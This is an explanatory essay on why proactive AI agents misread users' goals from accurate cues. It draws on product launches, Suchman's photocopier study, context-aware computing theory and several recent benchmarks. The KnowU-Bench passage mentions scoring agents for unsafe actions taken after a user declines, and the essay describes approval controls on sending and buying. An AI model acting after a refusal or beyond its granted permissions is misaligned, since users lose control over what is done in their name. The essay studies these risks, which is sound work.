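# Inferring a user's goals from observed situations: why proactive AI agents misread them

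## What a proactive agent observes and what it must infer

A proactive agent is an AI system that starts to help on its own judgement, without an explicit request. It infers what the user is trying to do from the records it can reach, such as email, photographs, a calendar or the contents of a screen. It can read these records correctly and still misjudge the user's purpose. Google described such a case in January 2026, when it launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photographs and other Google data. Woodward (2026) wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that hundreds of photographs of someone at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that this person loves golf, when they actually go there for their son.

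A cue is a fact about the situation that a sensor, log or screenshot can record. Here the cues are accurate, and they consist of hundreds of photos of the same face on a golf course, with dates and locations. More accurate image recognition would confirm them but would not show why the person goes. The reason matters once an agent acts on it. An agent that infers a love of golf might look for tee times or a sale on clubs, while a parent who comes to watch a child would have more use for the date of the next junior tournament. The interpretation gap is the difference between recording the scene correctly and inferring the user's goal correctly. Woodward suggests that the user tell Gemini "I don't like golf", which cancels the wrong inference but does not supply the right one.

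Personal Intelligence mostly answers requests, so a wrong guess about golf shows up when the user asks for something. Agents that act without being asked are now consumer products too. In September 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse* announced a personal agent that makes suggestions unprompted, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Later that month, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced always-on agents, at first only for Pro subscribers. On December 2, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced access for Plus subscribers worldwide.

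### From cue to intervention

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show how proactive agents differ from reactive ones. John sends the user an email suggesting a meeting. A reactive agent waits for an instruction such as "schedule a meeting with John", while a proactive agent detects the email and offers to schedule the meeting. Five steps lie between the email and the offer, illustrated below with a few invented details.

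1. Record the cues. John's message came in at 9:40 and proposes Thursday at three. The user has opened it twice and then looked at Thursday in the calendar, which is empty.
2. Describe the scene, the whole set of cues at one moment. John has proposed a time, the user is free then, and no answer has gone out.
3. Infer the goal, meaning what the user is trying to bring about. Probably the user wants to accept.
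4. Judge whether there is a need, a point at which help towards the goal would be useful. If the user is already typing a reply, there may be none.
5. Choose an intervention, which covers anything the agent does that reaches the user or the world, from a reminder to a sent acceptance. The agent can also choose silence.

When an agent records and describes a situation, a second observer could check its facts against the same inbox and calendar. To infer the user's goal, the agent must go beyond those facts and work out what the invitation means for this user. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that this inference is the main difficulty for current agents.

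Few systems carry out the steps one by one. Lu and colleagues combine them in a single function, Pₜ = f(Eₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ). Eₜ stands for events the agent captures, such as an arriving email, Aₜ for the user's own activity, such as typing, and Sₜ for the state of the environment, such as the open web pages. The output Pₜ is either a proposed task or nothing. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but the output doesn't include the user's goal. Someone who sees only a bad proposal cannot tell whether the agent misread the email, mistook what the user wanted, or understood both and chose a poor moment. Each of these errors needs a different fix, so it is useful to describe the steps separately even when one model does them all at once.

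### Three kinds of error

John's email can go wrong at each of these places.

Suppose John wrote "Thurs. at 3" but the agent's text recognition returned "Tues. at 3", so the agent offers to accept for Tuesday. This is a perception error, a wrong record of the cues. The rest of the agent's reasoning may be faultless, and anyone who compares its log with the email will find the mistake.

Now suppose the agent correctly records the message, the two times the user opened it, and the user's look at the calendar. It infers that the user wants the meeting, but the user was hoping to find a clash on Thursday and a polite excuse to decline. Someone who checked the log against the inbox would find no error. This is a misreading, which is a wrong inference about the user's goal or need, drawn from cues that the agent recorded correctly. Only the user can show what they wanted, by saying so or by what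 they do next.

In another version, the agent has the facts right and correctly infers that the user would like to see John on Thursday. It sends an acceptance at once, but the user had meant to clear the time with a colleague first and now has to write to John again. The fault lies in the agent's decision about when and how to act. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it put its offer on the screen while the user was presenting to a room, or if it kept quiet until John gave the slot to somebody else.

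In real use, proactive agents make both perception errors and errors about what the user needs. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that works from sensors in everyday surroundings. It offered unwanted help with cheap, everyday goods to a user who wanted such help only with expensive ones, such as smartphones, and it suggested bus times at stops that users rarely used. In these cases the system perceived the situation correctly but misjudged the need. In other cases, motion blur or an obstructed view gave the vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text) a poor image to reason from, causing both unneeded help and missed needs. A better camera would help with the blur but not with the unwanted shopping help. *ProAgent* found that learning preferences from that kind of user's feedback removed some of the unneeded offers.

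*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists the problems Google knew about when it launched Personal Intelligence, and these are harder to sort. Several are plain misreadings. For example, the model sees a receipt for heavy metal tickets and suggests more concerts, though the user bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. In its own testing, Google had seen the model confuse one person's tastes with another's, and shared household accounts make this more likely. In other examples the model is right about the user but applies the fact where it is irrelevant, which Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision". Someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and the model considers only running socks.

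Other items on the list are closer to perception errors. The model may wrongly note that the deadline for a graduate programme has passed, which checking the date would correct. It may mistake a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend, because the wording of an email is ambiguous. It may summarise last month's activities from a fraction of them.

A user buys the first volume of a series and returns it the next day, but the model still recommends the second. Venkatachary traces this to the assumption that a recorded transaction is a completed action. Whether it counts as a misreading depends on what else the agent could have seen. If the user's inbox also held a refund notice, the agent's record was incomplete, and a better search would have fixed it. If the user returned the book in a shop, there may have been no message to find. The same applies when a model suggests an anniversary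 dinner with a partner the user has left. The booking history is accurate but out of date, and the user's email may not mention the separation.

Another fault on the list is failing to apply what the user has already said. For example, a user tells the model "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The system didn't have to guess this preference, because the user had stated it.

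Venkatachary gives no rates for these errors, so the list shows which kinds Google knew about, but not how often they happen. Stein later invited users, in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (November 2026), to connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to Personal Intelligence in Search. Connecting these gives the model more transactions and documents to draw inferences from.

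### Goal, need and permission

Even after an agent correctly infers that the user wants to meet John, it must still infer whether the user wants help. Many people prefer to answer their own mail, and writing a two-line reply takes less time than reading and approving a suggestion. Lu and colleagues represent the need for help with a separate variable, Nₜ, which is 1 when the user needs assistance and 0 otherwise. If the agent proposes a task, it succeeds when the user accepts. If it proposes nothing, it succeeds when Nₜ is 0 and fails when Nₜ is 1. This definition credits the agent for correctly staying silent, which a count of accepted offers would not.

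Permission is separate from both the user's goal and their need for help. In one of OpenAI's examples for its dots, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now on sale for $300 less. The dot detects the lower price and checks the shop's price-match policy. The goal is fairly clear, because few people would turn down $300, and the user also needs help if they have not seen the sale. OpenAI still has the dot wait for the user's approval before it starts a refund request.

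Other controls apply earlier, by separating permission to read from permission to act. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reported that dots can review connected apps between conversations, but only with read-only access. Users of Meta's Muse decide whether it may only read their email or also send it, and Meta has it check with them before it sends a message or buys something. Purchases that Plus subscribers in the United States make through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*.

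These controls limit the damage from a misreading but don't make misreadings less likely. A dot with read-only access to a user's mail can still conclude that the user likes heavy metal. An agent that asks before every purchase can still ask about the wrong one, and the user has to stop to decline it. Google also restricts some inferences. Woodward writes that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks.

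*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate a phone, tests need and permission together. In one situation, the user arrives at the office in the morning, and the agent may order coffee, ask whether to order it, or stay silent. The right choice depends on the user's routine. Each such situation is run with four simulated users, a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, so the same trigger can call for different decisions. If the agent asks and the user declines, the agent has to leave the matter alone, and the scoring includes a check for unsafe actions after a refusal. A user who declines may still want coffee but prefer to walk out and get it. How sure an agent should be before it asks or acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do, but it must respect a refusal however sure it is that the user wants coffee.

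### Counting right and wrong interventions

Most studies of proactive agents score them with a few classification measures. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of assistants that work from a first-person view, lists precision, recall, F1 and accuracy as the usual ones, and notes that some studies add a false-alarm rate to measure unnecessary interventions.

In a hypothetical example, an agent could have stepped in at 100 moments, and the user had a need at 20 of them. The agent intervened 25 times. It gave the right help at a moment of need 15 times, and it intervened 10 times when the user needed nothing.

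| | User had a need | User had no need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent intervened | 15 correct interventions | 10 false alarms |
| Agent stayed silent | 5 missed needs | 70 cases of warranted restraint |

Precision is the share of interventions that were right, 15 out of 25 or 60%. Recall is the share of needs that the agent met, 15 out of 20 or 75%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. It can also be written as 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 10 + 5), where the 10 false alarms and 5 missed needs count equally, case for case. That weighting may be acceptable for reminders, but it is a poor fit for an agent that spends money.

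Accuracy, the share of all moments the agent handled correctly, is (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%. An agent that never acted would score 80%.

The term "false-alarm rate" covers more than one calculation. The agent intervened at 10 of the 80 moments without a need, a rate of 12.5%, but those 10 make up 40% of its 25 interventions. The lower figure also depends on how finely the evaluator divides time. Adding 900 quiet moments from the night, when the user needs nothing and the agent does nothing, lowers it to about 1% (10 out of 980), although the user is still interrupted ten times and precision, recall and F1 are unchanged. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark for proactive agents, counts in time steps. Its false detection rate concerns steps at which the agent acts unnecessarily, and its missed need rate concerns steps at which it fails to respond to a real need. Comparing such rates across studies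 requires checking what each one divides by.

None of these measures separates the three kinds of error, and misreading the goal can even improve an agent's score. Suppose that 4 of the 10 wrong interventions had come at moments of real need but offered the wrong help, as when the user wants to decline John's invitation and the agent offers to accept it. Precision is still 60% and recall still 75%. But only 6 interventions now count as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate falls from 12.5% to 7.5%, although the user got no more useful help.

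All of these counts also depend on who supplied the label, the answer against which an evaluator scores the agent. Lu and colleagues had three annotators judge each proposed task and took the majority view, so their data reflects what outsiders thought the user needed. *ProAgent* acknowledges that some of its apparent false detections may arise because its human annotators' judgments are subjective. An annotator who saw only the golf photographs might well mark "loves golf" as correct, and the agent would then get full marks for a misreading.

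## Telling observable cues apart from what a situation means to the user

The interpretation gap was a problem for designers long before AI agents existed. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a Xerox research report that became a book in 1987, Suchman filmed people using a photocopier with a built-in help system and compared what they were doing with what the machine could detect.

### A photocopier with a help system

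The copier was large and complicated, and its designers added the help system for first-time users. A user first answered on-screen questions about the original and the copies they wanted. The system used the answers to select a procedure, which it then treated as the user's plan. Sensors detected a few physical changes, such as a cover closing or paper going into the automatic document handler. After each change, the system worked backwards from the last step of the procedure until it found something still to do, then displayed the instruction for it.

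The user's goal should have been easy to infer here. A copier can only make copies, so few goals were possible, and the user had just stated one.

Suchman videotaped first-time users. Some worked in pairs, because two people who share a task tell each other what they think is going on. The transcripts have four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for displaying it.

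In one episode, two users wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The machine could make these only from loose sheets, so users first had to make an unbound master copy, page by page, on an attachment called the Bound Document Aid. The pair finished the master and ran off their copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order. They started again without changing the job description, since they were still making two-sided copies of a bound journal, and the screen told them to open the Bound Document Aid.

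One of them expected the machine to move on once it realised that they had "done all that", but when they confirmed the job again, they got the same instruction. Then one of them lifted the attachment and put it down, hoping the machine would register the step as done. Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had also opened and closed a smaller cover inside. In the end they went back to the opening questions and, with one of them remarking "Not anymore," changed the answer about whether the original was bound.

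The machine registered the positions of its covers correctly, and the job description was the one the users had given. But the system wrongly inferred that the users were at the start of the procedure. As Suchman explains, the job description still fitted their overall purpose but no longer fitted their immediate goal, which was to copy loose sheets. Only the history of the session showed the difference, and the system didn't record it.

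Earlier on the same tape, the missing history had caused no problems. The pair had repeated a job at a reduced size, and because the cover was still closed from the first attempt, the system skipped straight to the start button. It looked to the users as if the machine had followed what they were doing. This matters to anyone judging an agent from a demonstration, because the rule that worked here was the same one that failed later.

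The pages had come out in the wrong order, so the users might have wanted to remake the master copy or to run the existing one through again. A modern agent would have a log showing that the master existed, but the log would be identical in both cases. The users' conversation settled which they wanted, and the machine had no access to it.

In another episode, a user copying an unbound document of several pages put in only the first page, though the instructions asked for all of them. The machine's sensors could not distinguish the first page of a longer document from a one-page document, so it made four copies and reported the job complete. The user asked, "So it made four of the first?", took the next display as confirmation, and loaded page two. A person standing nearby would have caught the misunderstanding from the user's question.

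Suchman chose tasks known to trouble new users and did not count errors, so the transcripts show how such misreadings arise but not how often. The users were also talking aloud, and a language model that could hear them would probably have recovered from both mistakes. Most people working alone, however, do not narrate what they are doing.

Suchman concludes more generally that even people never establish the intent behind an action for certain. A description such as "making two-sided copies" covers an open-ended range of actions and circumstances. People still understand each other because they notice misunderstandings and repair them as they go. The copier's users could tell each other "we did that", but telling the machine had no effect.

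### What counts as context

Suchman's work encouraged computer scientists to give machines more information about the settings in which people use them. This effort became known as context-aware computing, and researchers soon disagreed about what context is.

*Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) defines context as "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity", where an entity is a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. Earlier definitions had listed examples, such as location and the people nearby, so developers could not tell whether anything not listed should count. Dey's definition gives them a test. Dey applies it to an indoor tour guide and counts the user's companions as context, because they may change which exhibits are of interest, but excludes the weather, because it does not affect an application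 used indoors.

Dey's strongest point is that a program can respond only to what somebody has decided it should record. In Dey's software, the Context Toolkit, a component called a widget collects one type of information, such as who is in a room, and an interpreter combines several types into a conclusion, such as that a meeting is in progress. The designer chooses the entities, the sensors and the rules of interpretation.

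In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish (2004) identifies four assumptions in this way of thinking: that context is a form of information, that a designer can say in advance what belongs to it, that what belongs to it stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that it is separate from the activity within it. Dourish rejects all four and holds that a fact becomes context only in relation to some activity on a particular occasion, through what the people involved are doing.

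When two people are discussing a book in a café, the café is background until one of them says it is too public and suggests going elsewhere. The café then becomes the topic, although nothing about it has changed. A list of cues drawn up beforehand could have included "location", but it could not have shown when the location would start to matter, because that depended on what the two people said.

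Dey's tour guide is open to the same objection. Suppose a visitor has come into the museum to get out of the rain. A bench near the door may then be more useful than a two-hour route. Dey's definition can include the rain, since it characterises the visitor's situation, but a developer who applied the test at the design stage would have left the weather out. A later text, *Context Awareness and Mobile Devices*, extended the definition to the environment around the user and the application, which covers the rain but doesn't show when it is relevant.

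Dey concedes that nobody can list which aspects of all situations are important, because they change from one situation to another. He also thinks end users are best placed to adapt an application to their own needs. The remaining dispute is whether a system can represent the meaning of a situation at all. Dourish thinks it may be impossible to separate meaning from the social world and encode it.

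In Dourish's view, the designer's effort shifts from encoding the user's context to showing users what the system is doing. One of his examples is network security, where people want to know whether a connection is secure enough for what they need to do now. They can't judge this from a fixed security rating, so Dourish and a colleague worked on displays of the system's current security state. Another example is software that lets people lay out documents freely, like cards on a table, and detects the piles and columns they form, so the structure comes from the user's work and isn't specified beforehand.

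Dourish offers no step-by-step method, and an agent that acts unprompted needs some encoding of the situation to compute its offer from. Dey's test is a reasonable guide to what the agent should record. Dourish's argument is a reason to treat the agent's conclusions from that record as guesses about one occasion, which may not hold on the next.

### Cues and characteristics in situation psychology

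Psychologists who study situations also separate cues from meaning, and they have ways to measure both. Their term for the meaning is characteristics, which describe what the situation is like for the person in it. Rauthmann and colleagues proposed eight of these in 2014, under the name DIAMONDS:

- Duty: there is a job to do, and it calls for attention to detail and rational thinking.
- Intellect: the situation gives a chance to show intellectual ability.
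- Adversity: someone faces criticism, blame or threat.
- Mating: potential romantic partners are present.
- pOsitivity: the situation is playful, enjoyable and simple.
- Negativity: it is stressful, frustrating or causes anxiety.
- Deception: someone might be deceitful.
- Sociality: social contact is possible, and close relationships exist or could develop.

People rate how far each psychological characteristic applies to a situation. Two meetings with the same colleague in the same room can have the same cues but very different ratings if the user expects praise at one and blame at the other.

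*Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2021) tested whether ratings like these would help an agent that manages a user's diary. When two meetings clash, the agent has to estimate which matters more. The study follows a design set out in *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021), in which an agent first perceives the social features of a situation, then works out their meaning, and finally predicts behaviour.

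The researchers recruited 278 people online. Each named five people they knew and described the relationships, then considered eight hypothetical meetings with one of the five, which gave 2,224 situations. For each meeting, participants rated the priority from 1 to 7 and each DIAMONDS characteristic from 1 to 6. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. An earlier study by the same group had predicted priority from the cues alone.

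| What the model received | Average error in predicted priority (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cues about the meeting and the relationship | 1.35 |
| Characteristics as the participants rated them | 0.98 |
| Characteristics that another model predicted from the cues | 1.37 |

Using participants' own ratings of how they saw the meeting cut the error by about 27%. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers replaced those ratings with predictions from the cues. This is to be expected, because such predictions add no new information about the user. A separate "comprehension" stage therefore won't close an agent's interpretation gap if it has only the same cues to work from.

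The cues carried some information about the characteristics. For duty, the model was off by 1.34 points on average, compared with 1.55 for a rule that always guessed the mean. For adversity and deception, it did not beat that rule by a statistically significant margin. How long two people have known each other and which of them is senior seem to be weak predictors of whether one of them expects blame.

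The 0.98 warrants some caution. The same people rated the characteristics and the priority in one sitting, so someone who thought a meeting important may have rated its duty higher as a result. The meetings were also hypothetical, so nobody had to miss one. Participants supplied some of the "cues", such as the quality of a relationship, so an agent with only a calendar and an inbox would have less information. An agent could also learn that a meeting is a high priority for the user without learning the user's goal for it.

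The characteristics may also be useful in explanations. In a second study, Kola and colleagues showed people an agent's advice to a fictional user, Alice, who had to choose between two meetings. She had arranged to swap updates with one colleague, while another needed her help with a task. The agent could justify its choice with a cue (Alice is expected to give help) or a characteristic (the second meeting involves more duty). Kola and colleagues concluded that characteristics can serve as a basis for explanations. An explanation based on a characteristic also gives the user something specific to disagree with.

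### A model of scene, context and behaviour

In February 2026, Jung and colleagues combined these ideas into a model for designers of AI agents. The model has three parts: *Scene* is the observable situation, *Context* is the meaning the user gives that situation, and *Human Behaviour Factors* are whatever makes an action more or less likely. The last part draws on three existing theories, including the theory of planned behaviour and a model of persuasive design.

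| Part | Component | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Actors | The people present |
| | Objects | Things that can move |
| | Background | Fixed surfaces and structures, such as floors and walls |
| | Activity | The sequence of actions a person performs |
| Context | Spatial | Layout, location, light, noise |
| | Temporal | Time of day, frequency, duration |
| | Interoceptive | Bodily signals, such as hormones, heart rate and breathing |
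| | Individual | The user's profile, interests and preferences |
| | Social and cultural | Relationships, culture, norms |
| Human Behaviour Factors | Attitude | How the person evaluates the behaviour |
| | Perceived opportunity | Physical (time, money, objects) and social (people, organisations, culture) |
| | Perceived capability | Physical (stamina, strength) and psychological (comprehension, reasoning, feelings) |
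| | Motivation | Automatic (habit, instinct) and reflective (evaluation, planning) |
| | Trigger | A signal that turns motivation into action |

The model runs through the table from top to bottom. The user perceives a scene and gives it a meaning. Attitude, opportunity and capability then shape motivation, and a trigger can turn motivation into behaviour. For example, the same living room may mean "my home" to one person and "someone else's home" to another, and the two will behave differently in it. Or suppose a commuter boards a bus after work and listens to music on a phone. A camera would record the activity, but according to the model, the behaviour is a habitual way to get some relief after a stressful day.

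Jung and colleagues derive five design principles from this. Behavioural alignment means helping at the level of what the user is doing, since a suggestion about long-term goals disrupts someone in the middle of a simple task. Contextual sensitivity means adapting to how the user experiences the situation, including its social norms. Temporal appropriateness means recognising when to offer help and when to wait. Motivational calibration means varying the strength and form of an intervention. For example, the agent might supply information if the user doesn't know how to do something, or change the surroundings if they are the obstacle. Agency preservation means the user can always postpone, reject or modify what the agent proposes.

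Jung and colleagues have not tested the model empirically, so there is no evidence yet that agents built on it would misread users less often than other agents. LG Electronics sponsored the work and employs three of the six authors.

The model is useful as a checklist, but its division between Scene and Context does not separate what an agent can record from what it has to infer. Context includes light, noise, time of day and heart rate, all of which sensors can measure. A fast heartbeat on the bus is still only a cue, since it might come from a bad day at work or from running to catch the bus. The music is ambiguous too, since the commuter could be learning a song for a choir. The model has a place for the correct explanation, but it does not describe how to find it.

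### Users who have not settled on a goal

*Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people often seek help precisely because they cannot yet specify what they need. Their goal is then unfinished, and better inference will not recover the missing part. This challenges the assumption, shared by each approach so far, that the user has a goal and the agent's difficulty is finding it.

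Kaur and colleagues distinguish four states of knowledge in their argument. A user may know something, know that something is missing, know something without having put it into words, or be unaware that there is anything to know. They reviewed six groups of earlier systems, from recommenders to planning agents, and judged that none fully supports a user in the last state. Systems that ask clarifying questions came closest. The others predict needs or choose actions from possibilities that their designers fixed beforehand.

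If that is right, a high confidence score offers little protection against misreading the user. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the user wants to accept John's meeting rather than decline it. The score compares only those two options. Perhaps neither the user nor the agent's designer has thought of sending a colleague instead. Kaur and colleagues therefore want an agent's commitment (how consequential and hard to reverse its action is) to depend on whether it understands enough to justify the action. An agent that understands the situation poorly should do only what the user can easily undo.

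The paper contains no experiment and does not estimate how often goals are unformed. Suchman offers some support, observing that what people intend in conversation often depends on how the other person responds, and that the response makes their own intention clearer to them. But unformed goals do not explain most of the misreadings described so far. The pair at the photocopier and the person who bought heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday knew what they wanted, and in each case the system missed it.

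Goals can also be partly formed. Someone who hasn't decided whether to meet John may still be sure of wanting to answer him by Wednesday. An agent can help with the settled part, for instance by sending a reminder on Wednesday morning, and leave the rest alone. Kaur and colleagues' claim is more plausible if they mean that agents should allow for gaps in a goal than if they mean that there is usually nothing to infer.

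A user who has not yet formed a goal is hard to tell apart from one whose goal is hidden, because both can leave the same record of opened messages and unfinished replies. One possible test is to ask users to say in their own words what they are trying to do, then ask again an hour later. A user with a hidden goal should give much the same answer both times, while an undecided user may have no answer at first or give a different one the second time.

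The first question would have to come before the agent offers anything. A user who sees a button marked "Accept Thursday at 3" may decide to accept because the button is there. If the evaluation then counts acceptance as success, as Lu and colleagues' does, the agent gets credit for inferring a goal it helped create.

### One document, three meanings

Before building anything, a designer can apply these distinctions to one scene by listing several things it could mean and looking for the fact that would tell them apart. For example, a charity worker's laptop has a five-page report to a funder open at ten past four on a Tuesday. The cursor is under the heading "Budget", which has one unfinished paragraph, and nobody has typed for 14 minutes. The calendar shows that the report is due at noon on Friday.

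In the first version, the user is reading the whole draft before going back to the budget. They want to check it themselves and don't need help. The agent should stay silent, because a pop-up offering to finish the paragraph would interrupt their reading on page two. The scrolling over the past 14 minutes distinguishes this version, because someone reading a draft on screen moves down it at a fairly steady pace. Someone reading on paper would leave no such trace.

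The second user cannot continue without the year's spending figures, which the finance office has promised to send. The user's goal is to complete the section, and the need is to know when the figures arrive. A good agent would watch the inbox and tell the user when they do, rather than fill the gap with last year's numbers, which the user might not notice before Friday. This version differs from the others in that the sent mail contains an unanswered request for the figures.

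The third user has the figures and has found an overspend, but has not decided whether to explain it in the report or telephone the funder first. The agent therefore has no finished goal to infer. If it added a fluent paragraph explaining the overspend, the paragraph's presence in the report would settle the question by default. The agent should leave the budget section alone and, if the user asks, set out both options. The user's indecision distinguishes this case from the others, and it may not be recorded anywhere.

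The deadline, the time of day and the length of the pause are the same in all three versions of the scene, so recording them more precisely would not help the agent distinguish between the versions. The DIAMONDS ratings might not help much either. All three users would probably rate the situation high on duty and intellect. The third might also report some adversity, but so might a user who is annoyed with the finance office. An agent could infer from those ratings that the report matters, but it would need something more specific to choose between staying silent, watching the inbox and discussing options.

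The agent could often recognise the first two versions from the scrolling log and the sent mail. Ruling those two out would not be enough to identify the third, because a user who had gone to make tea would leave the same record.

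## What more data adds and what it leaves out

Extra data narrows the interpretation gap only when it differs between the goals a user might have. In the charity worker's case, the scrolling log and the sent mail helped because they differed between versions of the scene, while the length of the pause did not. A builder who hopes more data will help the agent read users better has to decide which sensors to attach, how much recent history to pass on, what to remember for longer, and how much the model should reason before it answers. Experiments published since October 2025 have varied each of these.

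### Adding sensors

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes WAGIBench, a test built at Meta. A model receives up to four types of data about someone wearing smart glasses: video, speech, the contents of the person's apps, and a history of earlier recordings. It has to infer what the wearer wants a digital assistant to do.

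The researchers scripted 165 scenarios, each with a goal and the cues that should reveal it, and 348 participants acted them out. This produced 3,477 usable recordings of about 30 seconds each, 29 hours in all. In one script, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin and keeps an item of a different type in front of them. The goal is to look up whether that second item can be recycled. A language model wrote the app data, including calendars, messages and notes, for invented people. In about three quarters of the recordings, none of this data is relevant to the goal. The history consists of text descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same participant, at most one of them relevant.

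Scripting gives every recording a known label, unlike a folder of golf photographs. But whoever writes the script also puts enough cues in each scene to identify the goal. The benchmark is also built on the assumption that the wearer always wants help, so it tests whether a model can infer a goal but not whether it can recognise when the wearer needs help.

To measure what each type of data adds, the researchers compared video alone with video plus that data, using recordings where the data was relevant. The largest gains were 35% when models chose the goal from a list and 30% when they stated it themselves. Speech helped more than app data or history. In one outdoor clip, somebody gets hurt and a companion says they should look for a chiropractor online. The model's guess from the video alone was irrelevant, but with the transcript it proposed a search for chiropractors with free appointments.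 In another clip, a participant works through a to-do list. The model suggested a relaxing playlist when it had only the video, but not when it also had the transcript, in which the participant says they are not sure how to file their taxes.

In both clips, a speaker comes close to stating the goal. But the participants were following scripts, and people who are alone rarely talk through a list aloud, so audio would probably help less in daily use.

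The researchers suspected that app data and history helped less because the useful entries were hard to pick out from irrelevant ones. When they gave the models only the relevant entries, results improved by up to 12% over the full app data and by up to 5.6% over the full history, with smaller differences for the largest models. One wearer had a calendar entry for a game of Clue with a friend the next evening. The model did not use this entry when given all the app data, but when given the entry alone, it suggested videos about board-game strategy. Filtering did not always work. Another wearer had a university application due, but even when given only that calendar entry, the model suggested ideas for decorating a Christmas tree because there was one in the background.

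### Choosing a goal from a list and naming one

Each multiple-choice question in WAGIBench lists the scripted goal and three goals from other recordings. When the wrong options were very different from the right one, people chose correctly 97% of the time and the best model 91%. With similar options, such as looking up how to train a dog and how to care for a tree, people scored 93% and the best model 84%.

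Models did much worse when they had to state the goal in their own words. The best of them, GPT-4.1, averaged 55% on this task, compared with 88% on multiple choice across the whole dataset. A second model judged each stated goal, giving it 1 point if it was very relevant, half a point if it was borderline and nothing if it was irrelevant. Because borderline goals earned partial credit, the share rated very relevant could be lower than 55%.

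A list makes the task easier because it already contains the right goal with its details filled in. A model can often find that goal by matching an object in the video or by ruling out the other three, and guessing at random would score 25%. For the parent at the golf course, a list might offer both "book a tee time" and "find the date of the next junior tournament". Without the list, an agent has to think of the tournament itself, from photographs that mostly suggest golf. A proactive agent never gets such a list, so the 55% is the better guide to its task.

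Multiple-choice scoring can also mark a sensible answer wrong. In one clip a participant draws a vase, and the script's goal is to search for pictures of vases and flowers. Every human rater chose "tutorials for drawing" instead. The judge model could accept such an alternative. Its rankings of pairs of stated goals agreed with those of human raters 76.8% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (75.2%).

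The human scores come from 584 questions about unusually clear recordings, on which the annotators had agreed closely. Raters had only video and sound because they found the app data and history too hard to read in the annotation tool. Nobody asked people to state the goals in their own words, so there is no human score to compare with the 55%.

### From sensor streams to an inferred need

The wearable assistant in *ProAgent*, which offered unwanted shopping help, has to infer needs as well as goals. It goes from raw signals to an offer of help in five steps.

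1. A phone collects the cheap signals. Its location gives nearby places such as bus stops and shops, its motion sensor shows whether the user is moving, and its microphone picks up conversations, which the system transcribes.
2. These signals control the camera, which uses more power. By default it takes a picture every 60 seconds, but this becomes every 5 seconds when the user is moving or near a place where help is likely to be useful.
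3. An object detector lists what is in the picture, and the system uses the list to recognise the type of situation, such as shopping. It then retrieves the parts of the user's persona that apply. The persona is a set of short statements about the user, such as "I am price-sensitive", which come from the user or from earlier feedback.
4. A vision-language model receives the picture, the other signals, the persona statements and the last few records. It describes the situation, decides whether there is a need and, if so, picks a tool, such as a bus timetable or a price comparison.
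5. Before it shows anything, the system checks that the camera's view has stayed steady, which it takes as a sign of interest, and that it has not just shown something similar.

The persona supplies information that the other inputs lack. Two people looking at the same headphones in the same shop produce nearly identical signals, so only the persona's statement about prices gives the agent a reason to fetch a price comparison for one and not the other.

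For the evaluation, 20 participants recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities. The labels came from the participants, who later watched their own recordings and marked when they would have accepted help and what kind. The system's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than the alternatives', and it made up to 20.5% fewer false detections.

Removing the persona lowered F1 by 15.1%, and removing the recent history lowered it by 21.2%. The persona mainly helped the system find needs it would otherwise have missed, while the history mainly stopped it from offering the same help twice. The history's larger effect on F1 is therefore not evidence that it helped the system understand the user's goal better. Accuracy fell as the researchers added persona statements that did not apply to the situation. On a public dataset, retrieving only the relevant statements raised timing accuracy by up to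 13.9% and made the input 6.5 times shorter.

The same 20 people, mostly students and researchers with a mean age of 24, later rated help that the system had generated from recorded situations. More than 85% found the timing appropriate and 75% found the content useful. When labelling the recordings, some participants had not marked a reminder to get up from their desk as something they needed, but they accepted it when they saw it. Either they had overlooked the need, or they found it easy to agree to a harmless suggestion.

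### Minutes of recent history

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses real computer work instead of acted scenes. Volunteers, mainly students, let a program take a screenshot every second and log which application they were using. The researchers split more than 500 hours of this data into 28,528 events, mostly at the points where the user switched applications. In 7,222 of these events, the user was working with an AI assistant such as DeepSeek or Gemini.

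Those 7,222 events supply the labels. The researchers counted each moment a user turned to an assistant as a need, and they had a model sort the request into one of 16 categories, such as information lookup, coding or translation. The agent under test receives the preceding five minutes and predicts whether the user needs help and, if so, in which category.

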